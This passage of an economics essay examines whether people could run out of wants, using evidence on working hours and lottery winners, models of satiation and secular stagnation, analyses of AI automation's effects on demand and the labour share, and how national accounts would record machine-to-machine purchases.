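h = w^(−(η − 1)/(η + 1))

The table applies this formula to wages that rise by 2 percent a year.

| η | Yearly change in hours | Yearly growth of consumption | Years for hours to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | never |
| 1.26 | −0.2% | 1.8% | 300 |
| 1.5 | −0.4% | 1.6% | 170 |
| 2 | −0.7% | 1.3% | 100 |
| 10 | −1.6% | 0.4% | 42 |
| Fixed wants | −2% | 0 | 35 |

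The historical decline in working hours fits an η of about 1.5, within the range suggested by the evidence on happiness and taxes. The exact figure depends on how quickly work becomes tiring. If the burden of another hour rose with the square of hours worked, the same decline would imply an η of 1.75. Either way, hours have fallen about as fast as they would if people took a fifth of their productivity gains as leisure and four-fifths as goods, which they could do without being satiated.

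Comparisons between countries show the same pattern. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) finds that adults, including those without jobs, work an average of 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of countries and 18.9 in the richest third. An hour of work produces 23.5 times as much in the richer group. If people there wanted only what people in the poorer group produce, they could make it in little more than an hour a week.

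In the richest countries, people with higher wages work at least as long as others. If many people were close to satiation, the best paid should be the first to cut their hours. This evidence is only suggestive, since ambitious people may both earn more and work more.

Newer data cast doubt on whether growth shortens working hours at all. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, use surveys covering 97 percent of the world's population and conclude that economic development does not shorten the workweek. Gethin's *Global Working Hours* reports that hours per adult fall only slightly as countries get richer. Teenagers and old people work less because of schools and public pensions, but average hours between the ages of 20 and 59 stay about the same, since men work shorter hours and more women have jobs. These figures leave out housework, so some of the increase in women's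 paid work may have replaced unpaid work.

The two groups of researchers also disagree about what causes the decline in working hours. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, use a model with taxes and government transfers and find that income effects explain most of it. Gethin and Saez emphasise labour law, taxation, education and retirement benefits. Both could be right, because richer voters may prefer to take their leisure as longer schooling and earlier retirement. Neither explanation suggests that people in rich countries are running out of things they want to buy.

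### What lottery winners do

Lotteries isolate the income effect, because a prize makes people richer without changing their hourly pay. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to follow about 90,000 Americans who had won at least $30,000. Winners' earnings from work fell by about 11 percent. For each extra dollar of yearly income from the prize, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings and consumed 60 cents more.

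A household that wanted no more consumption would have cut its earnings by $1.25 for each extra dollar it received. At the same tax rate, that cut lowers take-home pay by a dollar, so consumption would have stayed the same. The average household made about two-fifths of that cut. Households in the top quarter by income came closer to the full cut, using more of the money to reduce work than to increase consumption, while those in the bottom quarter spent most of it.

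Swedish lottery winners cut back on work less than American winners do. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) estimates that they reduce their lifetime earnings by about 11 cents for each extra dollar, mostly by working fewer hours. Golosov and colleagues find that the gap between America and Europe remains when they use comparable measures, but they do not settle why it exists.

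Most of these prizes were modest, with the median American winner gaining about $44,000 after tax, or $1,900 a year if spread over a lifetime. Larger prizes have larger effects. The Independent reported that in research commissioned by Britain's National Lottery, 59 percent of people who had become millionaires gave up work straight away and 19 percent carried on. But a new millionaire can stop working and still buy a bigger house, so giving up a job doesn't show that someone has enough.

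### Keynes's fifteen hours

According to Boppart and Krusell, Keynes correctly predicted that working hours would fall but greatly overestimated by how much. A 48-hour week that shrank by 0.4 percent a year from 1930 would still be 32 hours in 2030. Reaching the 15 hours Keynes predicted would take a decline almost three times as fast.

Keynes's forecast of more leisure looks more accurate if we count hours over a lifetime. The economist Nicholas Crafts estimates in *The 15-Hour Week* (2022) that the hours a person in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and housework rose by 58 percent between 1931 and 2011, rather more than Keynes would have expected. Much of the increase came from longer retirement. In 1881, a 20-year-old man could expect to spend 49 percent of his remaining hours working, compared with 20 percent in 2011, according to estimates by Crafts quoted by The Roots of Progress.

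Longer lives account for part of that change. Expected lifetime work fell by 38 percent, from about 114,000 hours to 71,000. If men had lived no longer than in 1881, work would still have taken up 30 percent of their time. Retirement also helps explain why the working week stayed long, since people have to save for it while they work. People wanted more free time, as Keynes predicted, but also enough money to enjoy it.

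### How firms could invent their way out

People can have enough of every existing good and still want something new. Saint-Paul (2017), in *Secular Satiation*, which the *Journal of Economic Growth* published in 2021, asks whether firms would invent enough new goods to keep people from running out of wants. In his model, the utility from an amount c of any one good is

u = c − βc²/2

This reaches a peak at c = 1/β, after which more of that good is unwelcome. But there is no limit to how much people can gain from variety. If they divide their total consumption C equally among N goods, their utility is

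U = C − βC²/(2N)

The economy can use its output for consumption, for capital or for research that creates new goods.

Suppose β is 0.1, so people want exactly 10 units of each good. With 100 goods they consume 1,000 units and get a utility of 500. Each additional good would raise the utility ceiling by 5. Suppose it takes 20 units of output to invent one.

A planner who wanted to make people as well off as possible could cut consumption from 1,000 units to 980 for one year and use the other 20 for research that adds a new good. That year's utility would fall only from 500 to 499.8, because people close to satiation hardly miss the last few units. From then on, people could divide 1,000 units among 101 goods instead of 100, and their utility would be nearly 505 every year. The planner would therefore never let the economy settle at satiation.

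Firms instead compare the profit from a new good with the interest they could earn on the same money. They pay the market price for the 20 units of output that research uses, even though consumers would barely notice losing them. If an inventor can charge up to 10 percent above cost before rivals find it worthwhile to copy the good, selling 10 units a year earns a profit of 1, a 5 percent return on the research. If the market interest rate is also 5 percent, firms have no reason to invent anything more, and consumers remain satiated.

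But the same economy can also settle at a lower interest rate, with more goods. The table applies Saint-Paul's formulas to these invented numbers, assuming that people discount the future by 3 percent a year, capital wears out by 5 percent a year, and capital earns a third of all income.

| | Satiated market | Unsatiated market | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Amount of each good | 10 | 6 | 2.9 |
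| Number of goods | 100 | 177 | 364 |
| Capital (first column = 100) | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Total consumption | 1,000 | 1,062 | 1,062 |
| Utility | 500 | 743 | 907 |

Which market outcome occurs depends on what people expect. If they expect many new goods, they save more so that they can buy them. The extra saving builds capital and lowers the interest rate to 3 percent. At that rate, firms will invent a good even if it sells only 6 units and earns 0.6 a year, so the new goods appear as expected. If people expect few new goods, they have no reason to save beyond what it takes to buy 10 units of everything. The interest rate stays at 5 percent, and firms invent less, as people expected.

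Total consumption in the two market outcomes differs by only 6 percent, but utility differs by almost half. Measuring only the quantity of goods would therefore miss most of what the satiated economy had lost. With other numbers, firms in the unsatiated market could invent too many goods instead of too few, because they also profit from taking customers away from existing products.

In the satiated market, cheaper research leaves the economy with less capital and eventually fewer goods. It raises the return on inventing, so firms switch sooner, and at a higher interest rate, from building capital to inventing goods. Saint-Paul also describes a case in which interest rates are too high for firms to invent anything. A rise in productivity then reduces investment, because people can produce all they want with less capital.

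### Growth in a leisure society

Satiation need not stop growth. When Saint-Paul adds steadily rising productivity to the model and keeps working hours fixed, output can grow at the same rate in both markets. People in the satiated market always have enough of every existing good, but firms keep introducing new ones.

When people can choose their hours, the two markets grow at different rates. Suppose output would grow by 1.5 percent a year if hours stayed constant. With the numbers above, the economy could become what Saint-Paul calls a consumer society, in which people keep working full hours and output grows by 1.5 percent a year. It could also become a leisure society, in which hours fall by 0.5 percent a year and output grows by 1 percent. After a century, output would be about 4.5 times its starting level in the consumer society and 2.7 times in the leisure society, where people would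 work about 40 percent less.

Saint-Paul suggests that the United States and Europe may have followed these two paths, but his model does not test this, and differences in taxes and labour law could explain the same gap. A fall in working hours of half a percent a year is not evidence for the model either, because the simpler formula produces a similar decline without satiation.

Saint-Paul offers some evidence from a study of Engel curves by Moneta and Chai. In 1968, spending on some goods and services flattened out or even fell among richer households. For leisure services the peak later disappeared, presumably because firms had begun to offer a wider range. Saint-Paul acknowledges that this cannot show that the economy could have taken another path with less invention.

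Invention is also easy in the model, because inventing a new good always takes the same amount of output, however many goods already exist, and the new good always gives as much satisfaction as the old ones. If good ideas became harder to find, even a planner might eventually have to accept slower growth.

New goods can replace old ones instead of adding to the total number. Desmarchelier, Djellal and Gallouj (2017), in *Economic growth, business cycles and products variety*, simulated an economy of varied, interacting consumers and firms, in which consumers can have enough of a product. Growth continued without any increase in variety as long as new sectors kept appearing and old ones kept disappearing. This turnover was a more powerful source of growth than greater variety. Video streaming, for example, created a new market while rental shops closed. A simulation can show only that such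 growth is possible, but this means that a constant number of products doesn't imply that growth must end.

### When savings find no borrower

The economy in Saint-Paul's model always has full employment. Any output that people do not consume goes into capital or research, so nothing remains unsold. In a real economy, firms may want to invest less than people want to save.

Growth normally uses up a lot of saving. A country whose capital is worth three years of output has to add capital worth 6 percent of output each year to grow by 2 percent. If consumption stopped growing and firms needed no more capacity, they would have no reason to make that investment. Households would then be trying to save more than firms wanted to invest, unless they worked less and saved less.

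Lower interest rates can close the gap by encouraging firms to borrow and discouraging saving. But central banks cannot push rates far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than lend at a loss. With inflation at 2 percent, the lowest possible real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) is about −2 percent.

Suppose output at full employment is 100, the real interest rate is 1 percent, and households want to save 6 more than firms want to invest. If each percentage-point cut in the rate closes the gap by 1, lowering the rate to −2 percent leaves a gap of 3. Output then falls by 3 if households keep consuming the same amount. If they instead cut their spending by half of any income they lose, other people lose income too, and output falls by a total of 6.

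Economists call a lasting shortage of this kind secular stagnation. The American economist Alvin Hansen proposed the idea in the 1930s, and Lawrence Summers revived it in 2013.

Satiation alone does not cause secular stagnation. In Saint-Paul's model, the satiated market has the higher interest rate, because people who will soon have enough see no point in saving more. Caplan's exam answer also had positive interest rates for a similar reason. Secular stagnation requires people who do not want to consume more but keep accumulating wealth, whether for security, their heirs or their rank. The high saving of the richest Americans suggests that such people exist, even if their motives are unclear.

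### How debt can hide the shortage

If rich people save money they do not want to spend, other households can borrow and spend it, as many middle-class Americans did before 2008. In *Indebted Demand* (2021), Mian, Straub and Sufi model why this borrowing supports spending at first and weakens it later.

Their central assumption is that savers save a larger share of any permanent rise in income than borrowers do. Suppose borrowers borrow 100 from savers and spend it all, which raises demand by 100 that year. At an interest rate of 4 percent, they owe 4 a year in interest and cut their spending by that amount. If savers spend half of the interest and save the rest, demand is 2 lower each year until the borrowers repay the loan. If the savers already have all they want, they spend none of the interest, and demand is 4 lower each year.

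The central bank can make up for the lost demand by cutting interest rates. If rates fall from 4 percent to 2 percent, a yearly payment of 4 covers the interest on a debt of 200 instead of 100, so borrowers borrow and spend another 100. But the relief is temporary, because returning rates to 4 percent would now double the payments. Each further boom requires lower rates and adds more debt. Eventually rates reach their lowest possible level while demand is still too weak, which Mian, Straub and Sufi call a debt trap.

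They argue that escaping it requires less conventional policies, such as redistributing from savers to borrowers or reducing the causes of high inequality. Redistribution works in the model because borrowers spend more of each dollar than savers do. If nobody wanted to consume more, moving money around would not increase spending.

How well this theory describes the world depends on whether rich people save a larger share of their lifetime income, and the evidence on that is disputed. Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023 because inflation was too high, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent shortage of demand. Supporters of the theory can answer that large government deficits had temporarily made up for the shortage.

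### Why the cause of a slowdown matters

Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and their productivity doubles but their total output stays the same. If they choose to work less, each works 20 hours. If firms cut jobs because they cannot sell more, 50 people may still work 40 hours while the other 50 have no work.

Even the total burden of work is larger in the slump. If the burden of another hour is proportional to the hours already worked, a 40-hour week is four times as burdensome as a 20-hour week, so 50 people working full time bear twice the total burden of 100 people working half time. People without jobs also lose their pay, and many can no longer afford what they had before, even though the economy could easily provide it.

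Sharing out the work would help, but it would not fully satisfy people who wanted full-time pay to save. They could all afford to consume as much as before, but they could not all save as much as they wanted unless somebody invested the money.

Economists can distinguish the two kinds of slowdown by asking whether people would accept more work at the going wage. Someone who lost a job because of weak demand would accept, but someone who chose a shorter week would not. Wages and interest rates also help distinguish them. When people choose leisure, employers have to compete for their time, and interest rates can stay well above zero. Under weak demand, workers compete for jobs and interest rates fall as far as they can.

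A slowdown that people choose can still be a bad outcome. When the market is satiated in Saint-Paul's model, everyone who wants work has it and nobody would pay for more of any existing good. Yet people are much worse off than they could be, because firms never invented the goods that would have made more work worthwhile. Asking people what they want would not reveal this loss, because they cannot ask for products they have never imagined.

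## When automation moves income to people who have enough

Demand could also fall short if most people still want things but have lost the income to buy them. Imas illustrates this in his essay on AI and negative growth with a parable that Tom Cunningham suggested. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts using the owners' nets and ladders, and they spend all their wages on the two foods. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

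Someone then invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The workers who used to fish move to the coconut groves, and because fish is now much cheaper, they may be better off. But when someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, nobody needs the workers any more, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

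Output falls this far only if the owners control everything people need to produce food. If the workers could still use the old nets and ladders, they could feed themselves and trade with one another, though they would work by hand next to idle machines.

### Imas's model

Many papers that predict rapid growth from AI look only at what the economy could produce. If the wages in one industry add up to 10 percent of GDP, for example, they assume that cutting its labour costs to nothing would raise GDP by about 10 percent. Imas instead assumes that firms produce only what people will buy. Before he adds investment, his formula is

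output = baseline consumption / (1 − average propensity to consume)

Baseline consumption is what people would buy whatever their income. The average propensity to consume is the share of each extra dollar that people spend, averaged over workers and owners and weighted by each group's share of income. Spending raises output by more than the original amount because one person's purchase is another person's income, and that person spends part of it.

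| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Workers spend, per extra dollar | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Owners spend, per extra dollar | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38/0.38 = 100 | 40/0.765 = 52 |

In this example, AI lowers prices by 30 percent, but baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output falls by almost half, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

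If spending rose more in response to cheaper goods, it could make up for the lost wages. The next table uses the same propensities to show how far the labour share could fall before output dropped below 100.

| Baseline consumption after AI | Lowest labour share that keeps output at 100 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | 0% |

Imas writes that the labour share might have to fall a long way before output shrank, but that is true only if cheaper goods lead people to buy much more. With his own figure of 40, output would start to shrink once the labour share fell from 60 to just under 57 percent.

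Imas's second example adds investment, which makes the slump deeper because it falls along with sales. To keep output at 100 after the labour share collapses, firms would have to use the money that owners save, raising investment from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. Imas thinks this is unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable projects, and he assumes that interest rates cannot fall far enough to encourage that much investment. Firms with weak sales invest less instead, and output drops to about 37. This figure follows if baseline consumption stays at 23 and firms keep investing 15 percent of whatever they sell, since 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37.

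### Whether owners would spend or invest the money

The owners in the formula still spend 20 cents of each extra dollar, so they are not completely satiated. If they spent none of it, output in the first example would fall to 42 instead of 52. In practice, rich households' spending rises slowly as they get richer, so a low figure for owners is reasonable. The limit on baseline consumption is harder to defend. Imas bases it partly on the history of lighting, but Britons came to use thousands of times more light. He also concedes that AI could create new things for owners to buy, such as artificial companions, virtual reality and treatments that extend life.

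Owners might also pay for human company or performances. If each owner on the island hired 10 workers to sing, and paid each enough for 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, daily sales of fish and coconuts would rise from 200 to 2,200. A conversation with Imas and Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast presented this flow of money from human services back to automated goods as a reason the human part of the economy might shrink. But it helps total output, because the singers buy what the machines produce.

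Caballero reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Imas about what happens when income moves to people who save a lot. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, capital owners value wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer. In the long run, the interest rate at which they will hold their wealth is

interest rate = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is their wealth, ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, and θ measures how much they value wealth. If ρ is 4 percent and θ is 1, tripling W from 1 to 3 lowers the interest rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. The owners' consumption rises only from 0.02 to 0.03 and can never exceed 0.04, so they behave much like people who nearly have enough.

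The lower interest rate makes it worthwhile to keep more capital, and more capital makes the owners richer still. The economy can therefore settle with either little capital or a lot. It moves from the first state to the second only if investors are too optimistic about AI for long enough to build a great deal of capital. If they correct their expectations too soon, the economy falls back to the state with little capital.

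Workers earn more in the high-capital state, although their share of income is smaller. That result depends on a limit to firms' use of AI, set by things like data and electricity. Until firms reach the limit, AI labour grows in step with conventional capital and wages stay flat. Once they reach it, extra savings go into conventional capital, which makes each worker more productive.

Caballero assumes, rather than shows, that investment would absorb the owners' savings. In the model, the interest rate can fall as far as necessary, and everything produced is sold. Imas assumes that the rate gets stuck. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also treats the shift of income from wages to profits as a source of finance for investment. It builds on 1950s work by the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who linked a country's saving to how its income is divided between wages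 and profits.

Imas's example also depends on workers losing their wages permanently. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), an article from a pro-automation think tank, cites government figures showing that about 66 percent of Americans who lost jobs they had held for at least three years had found work again. Among those aged 25 to 54, the figure was 74.5 percent. Most of those who found full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. These workers could look for jobs in industries that still needed people, so the figures are weak evidence about an economy where AI can do nearly everything.

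Imas concludes that AI probably will not make economies shrink. He expects a gradual transition, new products, and political pressure for measures such as more social insurance or shorter working weeks long before output fell. He thinks weak demand is more likely to keep growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. But he takes the danger seriously, as Fortune (2026) reported, and notes that losing their wages could hurt workers badly even if GDP kept rising.

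### Firms that lay off one another's customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why companies might keep automating even when it loses them customers. Suppose a worker costs 100 and an AI system that does the same job costs 30. Replacing the worker saves the firm 70. The worker recovers 30 of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. They would have spent half of the other 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses sales of 35. If seven firms share those sales equally, the firm that replaced the worker loses only 5.

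Some jobs are harder to automate than others. If the extra cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from 0 for the easiest job to 100 for the hardest, each firm automates until that cost reaches 65, which is the 70 it saves minus the 5 it loses in sales. If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the full loss of 35 from the 70 saved, and stop when the extra cost reached 35.

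| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Share that would maximise total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% |
| 7 | 65% | 35% |
| Very many | 70% | 35% |

Firms automate too much even if they all foresee the result. Each firm earns more by automating 65 percent of its jobs, whatever its rivals do, so a promise to automate less would not last. Owners and workers both end up worse off than if firms had held back. If laid-off workers instead found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

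Of the policies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated job fully corrects the problem. In this example the tax would be 30, equal to the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates a job. A universal basic income raises living standards but doesn't change how much a firm saves from each layoff. Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, but firms would still automate 61 percent of jobs even if workers received all the profits.

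This is a good explanation of why firms might automate too much, but it does not show that output would fall. In the basic model, AI and workers produce the same amount, and prices drop until everything sells, so the loss appears in revenue and profits. The model also covers only one industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries would make the problem worse, since people laid off in one industry buy less from all of them. But a larger model would also have to include the money that owners save or spend elsewhere, which could offset some of the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that layoffs were not yet large enough for the effect to show up in company profits.

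*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a trap that firms could escape by acting together. Each firm in a town can either keep a team of specialists who work with AI or replace the team and pay for AI by use. A team does better work and needs less AI per dollar of sales, but the firm has to pay the team's wages even when business is slow.

Suppose each firm sells 75 to outside clients. A team costs 25 in wages, and its members spend 15 of that at local firms. After paying for AI, a firm with a team keeps 90 percent of its sales, and a firm without a team keeps 60 percent.

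| | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Profit of one firm that does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms keep teams | 90 | 56 | 54 |
| All firms automate | 75 | 45 | 42.5 |

In either case, no firm gains by changing on its own, so both can last, although every firm earns more in the first. When firms can reorganise only from time to time, the outcome may depend on what they expect. They rebuild their teams if they expect the local market to grow, and automate if they expect it to shrink. Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams, which could end once all the teams were back.

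The trap occurs because payments for AI leave the town. The AI company's staff and shareholders may spend or invest that money elsewhere, so the model is better evidence that particular places could decline than that the whole economy would.

### When workers save too little

*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, shows how automation could reduce output even if everyone still wanted more and every machine was in use. People in the model work when young and live on their savings when old. They produce "corn", which stands for goods made with software and physical capital, and "prayers", which stand for services that need a human.

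Suppose a new technology makes software last longer. Programmers' work becomes more valuable, so their wages rise, and some people who sold prayers become programmers. The young save more out of their higher wages, which pays for more capital, and output grows. But old software accumulates, and firms need fewer programmers to write new code. Many go back to selling prayers, which lowers wages for that work too. The young now save less, while the old spend everything they have before they die. The stock of capital shrinks, and output can end up lower than before the invention.

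In one simulation Imas reports, people save 20 percent and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70 percent. National income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below where it began. Capital falls by 65 percent and wages by 25 percent. When people save 85 percent instead, the same change leaves them permanently better off. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), a related paper, finds that small improvements in robots can make later generations worse off even where large ones make them better off.

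In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff, one of the economists behind the model, calls this a case of demand limiting supply. He means that young people cannot afford to buy enough capital, whereas in Imas's model the goods themselves go unsold. Interest rates should differ between the two cases. They would be high if capital was scarce, but very low if owners were saving money that nobody wanted to borrow.

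Giving money to people who will spend it helps if goods are going unsold, but could make matters worse if the economy is short of capital. In that case, governments should instead build up capital themselves or move income from the old to the young, who save for retirement.

*Robots Are Us* depends on the assumption that owners spend their wealth and leave nothing to the next generation. Kotlikoff defends this assumption by saying there is little evidence that older people in rich countries care about later generations as a whole. But the richest households save a great deal and often keep their fortunes into old age, so their heirs would inherit much of the capital. If AI income goes mainly to the very rich, a shortage of capital is therefore less likely and weak consumer spending is more likely.

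Automation could also reduce output by taking away the jobs in which people gain experience. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, find that automating junior work can lower output when it saves firms little money, because fewer people then enter careers that depend on experience.

### The falling labour share

American income has already been moving away from workers. Their share of nonfarm business output fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to official figures quoted by Popular Information. Fortune (2026) reported a share of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a 1.6 percent fall over the following year, which would make the share about 53 percent.

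Consumer spending has not fallen along with the share of income paid as wages. It was about 66 percent of American GDP in 2000 and about 68 percent in 2025. Spending does not depend on wages alone, because retired people receive pensions and government benefits, many workers own stock, and some households borrow.

In Imas's formula, a fall of this size in the labour share would by itself reduce output by 18 percent. But American output grew by more than two-thirds between 2000 and 2026. The formula fits that growth only if baseline consumption roughly doubled, and population growth would account for only part of that increase. Lost wages may still have slowed growth somewhat. Other sources of demand outweighed any such effect over 26 years, but they might not if AI caused a similar fall in five.

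*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar 2026) compares a rough set of American data with two simulated economies. In one, automation raises consumption and capital, and in the other it lowers both. The paper places the United States near the boundary between the two. The bad case is meant as a stress test and rests on severe assumptions. For example, when about half the possible automation has taken place, existing capital wears out or becomes obsolete at 18.5 percent a year instead of 6 percent. Even in the bad case, goods do not pile up for lack of buyers, because prices adjust so that everything sells.

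### Giving everyone a share of the capital

If most income goes to the owners of capital, governments could make everyone an owner. Imas favours a state-owned investment fund (a sovereign wealth fund) that would pay each citizen a regular dividend. People could then buy what the machines produced even if they had no wages. He would not let them sell their stakes, because anyone who sold under pressure or fell for a fraud could end up with no income.

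The Alaska Permanent Fund pays the state's residents a yearly dividend, but it is much smaller than the one Imas's first example would require if wages nearly disappeared. In that example, workers have to receive 57 percent of income to keep output at 100. If wages were only 5 percent, the fund would have to pay out the other 52 percent, or about $47,000 a year per person at today's American output of roughly $90,000 per person. Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in 2025. The United Arab Emirates, which Imas also mentions, has far larger funds but does not pay a regular dividend to every citizen.

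Imas argues that a fund would avoid the harm that taxes on profits or innovation can do to growth. But the government first has to get the assets. Alaska used oil revenue. A country without that revenue would have to raise taxes, borrow, or require companies to hand over shares, and investors who expected to lose shares might invest less, much as they would under a tax. Starting early would reduce the cost, since the fund could buy assets gradually and grow as they gained value.

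Broad ownership could help with a shortage of either customers or capital, as Imas notes, because people would receive income to spend while the fund kept its assets invested. The right dividend would depend on which shortage was worse. The fund should pay out most of its returns if goods were going unsold, but reinvest more of its returns if wages had fallen so far that young workers could no longer save.

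## How machines can be each other's customers

A state fund can give people the money to buy what machines make, but if people already had enough, much of the machinery would still stand idle. The spare capacity could serve other machines. Some of the demand from machines exists only because a person will buy the final product. Some of it expands what the economy can produce, and in future some might serve AI systems' own aims. Statisticians treat these three kinds of purchases very differently.

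### What GDP counts

Suppose a parcel firm sells deliveries worth 100 to households and pays a computing company 60 to plan the routes. Sales add up to 160, but GDP is only 100, because the computing is intermediate demand, like the tyres a carmaker buys. If AI agents at a dozen companies resold parts of the route planning to one another, total sales might reach 1,000, but GDP would still be 100.

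If the parcel firm instead spends the 60 on servers that will last for years, GDP is 160, with 100 of consumption and 60 of investment. *IARIW Course 2022* (Van de Ven, 2022) describes the "use table" in which statisticians separate inputs from final purchases, one product at a time.

AI models can count as investment too. Strassner reports in *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* that the new international standard lists AI as a sub-category of computer software. Statisticians value a model at its market price if a firm buys it, and at cost if the firm makes its own. A company that spends 60 on training its own model therefore adds 60 to investment, even if the model proves useless.

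An AI system that bought things for its own ends would not appear in national accounts as a buyer. The UN Statistics Division's *2025 SNA* defines a separate unit as an entity that can own assets, take on debts and trade in its own right. AI systems cannot legally do this today, so statisticians assign their purchases to whoever owns them. If the owner is a company, the purchase cannot be consumption, because companies do not consume in national accounts.

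| What the parcel firm's 60 buys | How statisticians record it | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computing to plan deliveries | Intermediate input | 100 |
| Servers to expand the business | Investment | 160 |
| Electricity for a project the firm's AI pursues for itself | Intermediate input | 100 |
| Servers for the same project | Investment | 160 |

If AI systems used a lot of electricity for their own purposes, the national accounts could make the economy look like one whose companies had high running costs. If the law ever let AI systems own property and sign contracts, they might qualify as institutional units, and statisticians would have to decide whether to count them as consumers.

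In *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (2025), the engineer Ralph Mao argues that "AI consumption", which statisticians now record as investment or intermediate goods, could replace human consumption and sustain growth. He suggests watching for a falling share of household consumption in GDP and a growing share of profits from sales between businesses. The consumption share is the better sign, because sales between businesses also rise whenever a firm pays another company for work its own staff used to do.

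### Machines that build machines

A small model shows how far an economy could grow without people wanting more. Suppose each machine makes 0.5 units a year of either consumer goods or new machines, 10 percent of machines wear out each year, and people want a total of 10 units of consumer goods a year. The economy starts with 100 machines, and their owners devote all output that people do not consume to new machines.

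| Year | Machines | Output | People consume | New machines | Machines that wear out | Human share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 2 | 130 | 65 | 10 | 55 | 13 | 15% |
| 3 | 172 | 86 | 10 | 76 | 17 | 12% |
| 4 | 231 | 115 | 10 | 105 | 23 | 9% |

After ten years there are about 2,200 machines, and people consume less than 1 percent of what the machines make. GDP grows by 30 percent in the second year and later by nearly 40 percent a year, and all of that growth is investment.

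If the owners want nothing except the 10 units, 25 machines are enough. They make 12.5 units a year. People consume 10 of these, and the other 2.5 replace worn-out machines. Growth is zero. Owners who start with 100 machines would have 75 too many, and could stop building for 13 years while the surplus wore out. GDP would drop from 50 to 10 at once, although nobody would consume any less.

The technology is the same in both cases. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the general formula:

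growth of machines = s × A − d

A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, d is the share of machines that wears out each year, and s is the share of output that goes into new machines. In the first year of the table, s is 0.8, so growth is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 30 percent. The economy with 25 machines has the same A and d, but its owners have cut s to 0.2, so growth is zero.

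A very small surplus is enough to start the growth. If owners reinvest everything people don't consume, an economy that starts with 26 machines instead of 25 has about 860 after 20 years.

Human consumption slows this economy's growth. If people consumed 20 units a year instead of 10, the 100 machines would grow to only 187 in three years instead of 231, and if they consumed 40, there would be no growth. In Imas's model, by contrast, output shrinks when people spend too little, because firms invest only if they expect to sell to consumers. In this economy, the owners always want more machines, so every unit people consume would otherwise have become a machine. Which model better describes an AI economy depends on whether its owners would behave this way.

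Real machines also need energy, minerals and land. Trammell and Korinek doubt that these will stop growth soon, since natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if resources were in fixed supply and always earned even 5 percent of income, machines could not keep growth going just by building more machines. They would multiply the effect of better technology, so that an improvement of 1 percent a year would produce growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when machines earn a third of income, as they roughly do now. If resources became harder to replace as the number of machines grew, their share of income would rise and growth would be slower.

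### Coal and iron to make more coal and iron

The idea that production could be its own market is more than a century old. Its boldest advocate was the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky (1865–1919). According to Burlamaqui's *Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism* (2025), later economists such as Keynes and Schumpeter praised him as a pioneer of business-cycle theory.

Karl Marx had divided the economy into two departments, one making means of production, such as machines and coal, and the other making consumer goods, and worked out how much each must buy from the other for both to grow. Tugan-Baranovsky noticed that Marx's sums still work if the consumer department shrinks, provided the other grows enough. In a 1901 book on English commercial crises, he concluded that total demand for goods could rise while total consumption fell. He thought gluts happened because industries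 grew out of proportion with one another, not because people consumed too little.

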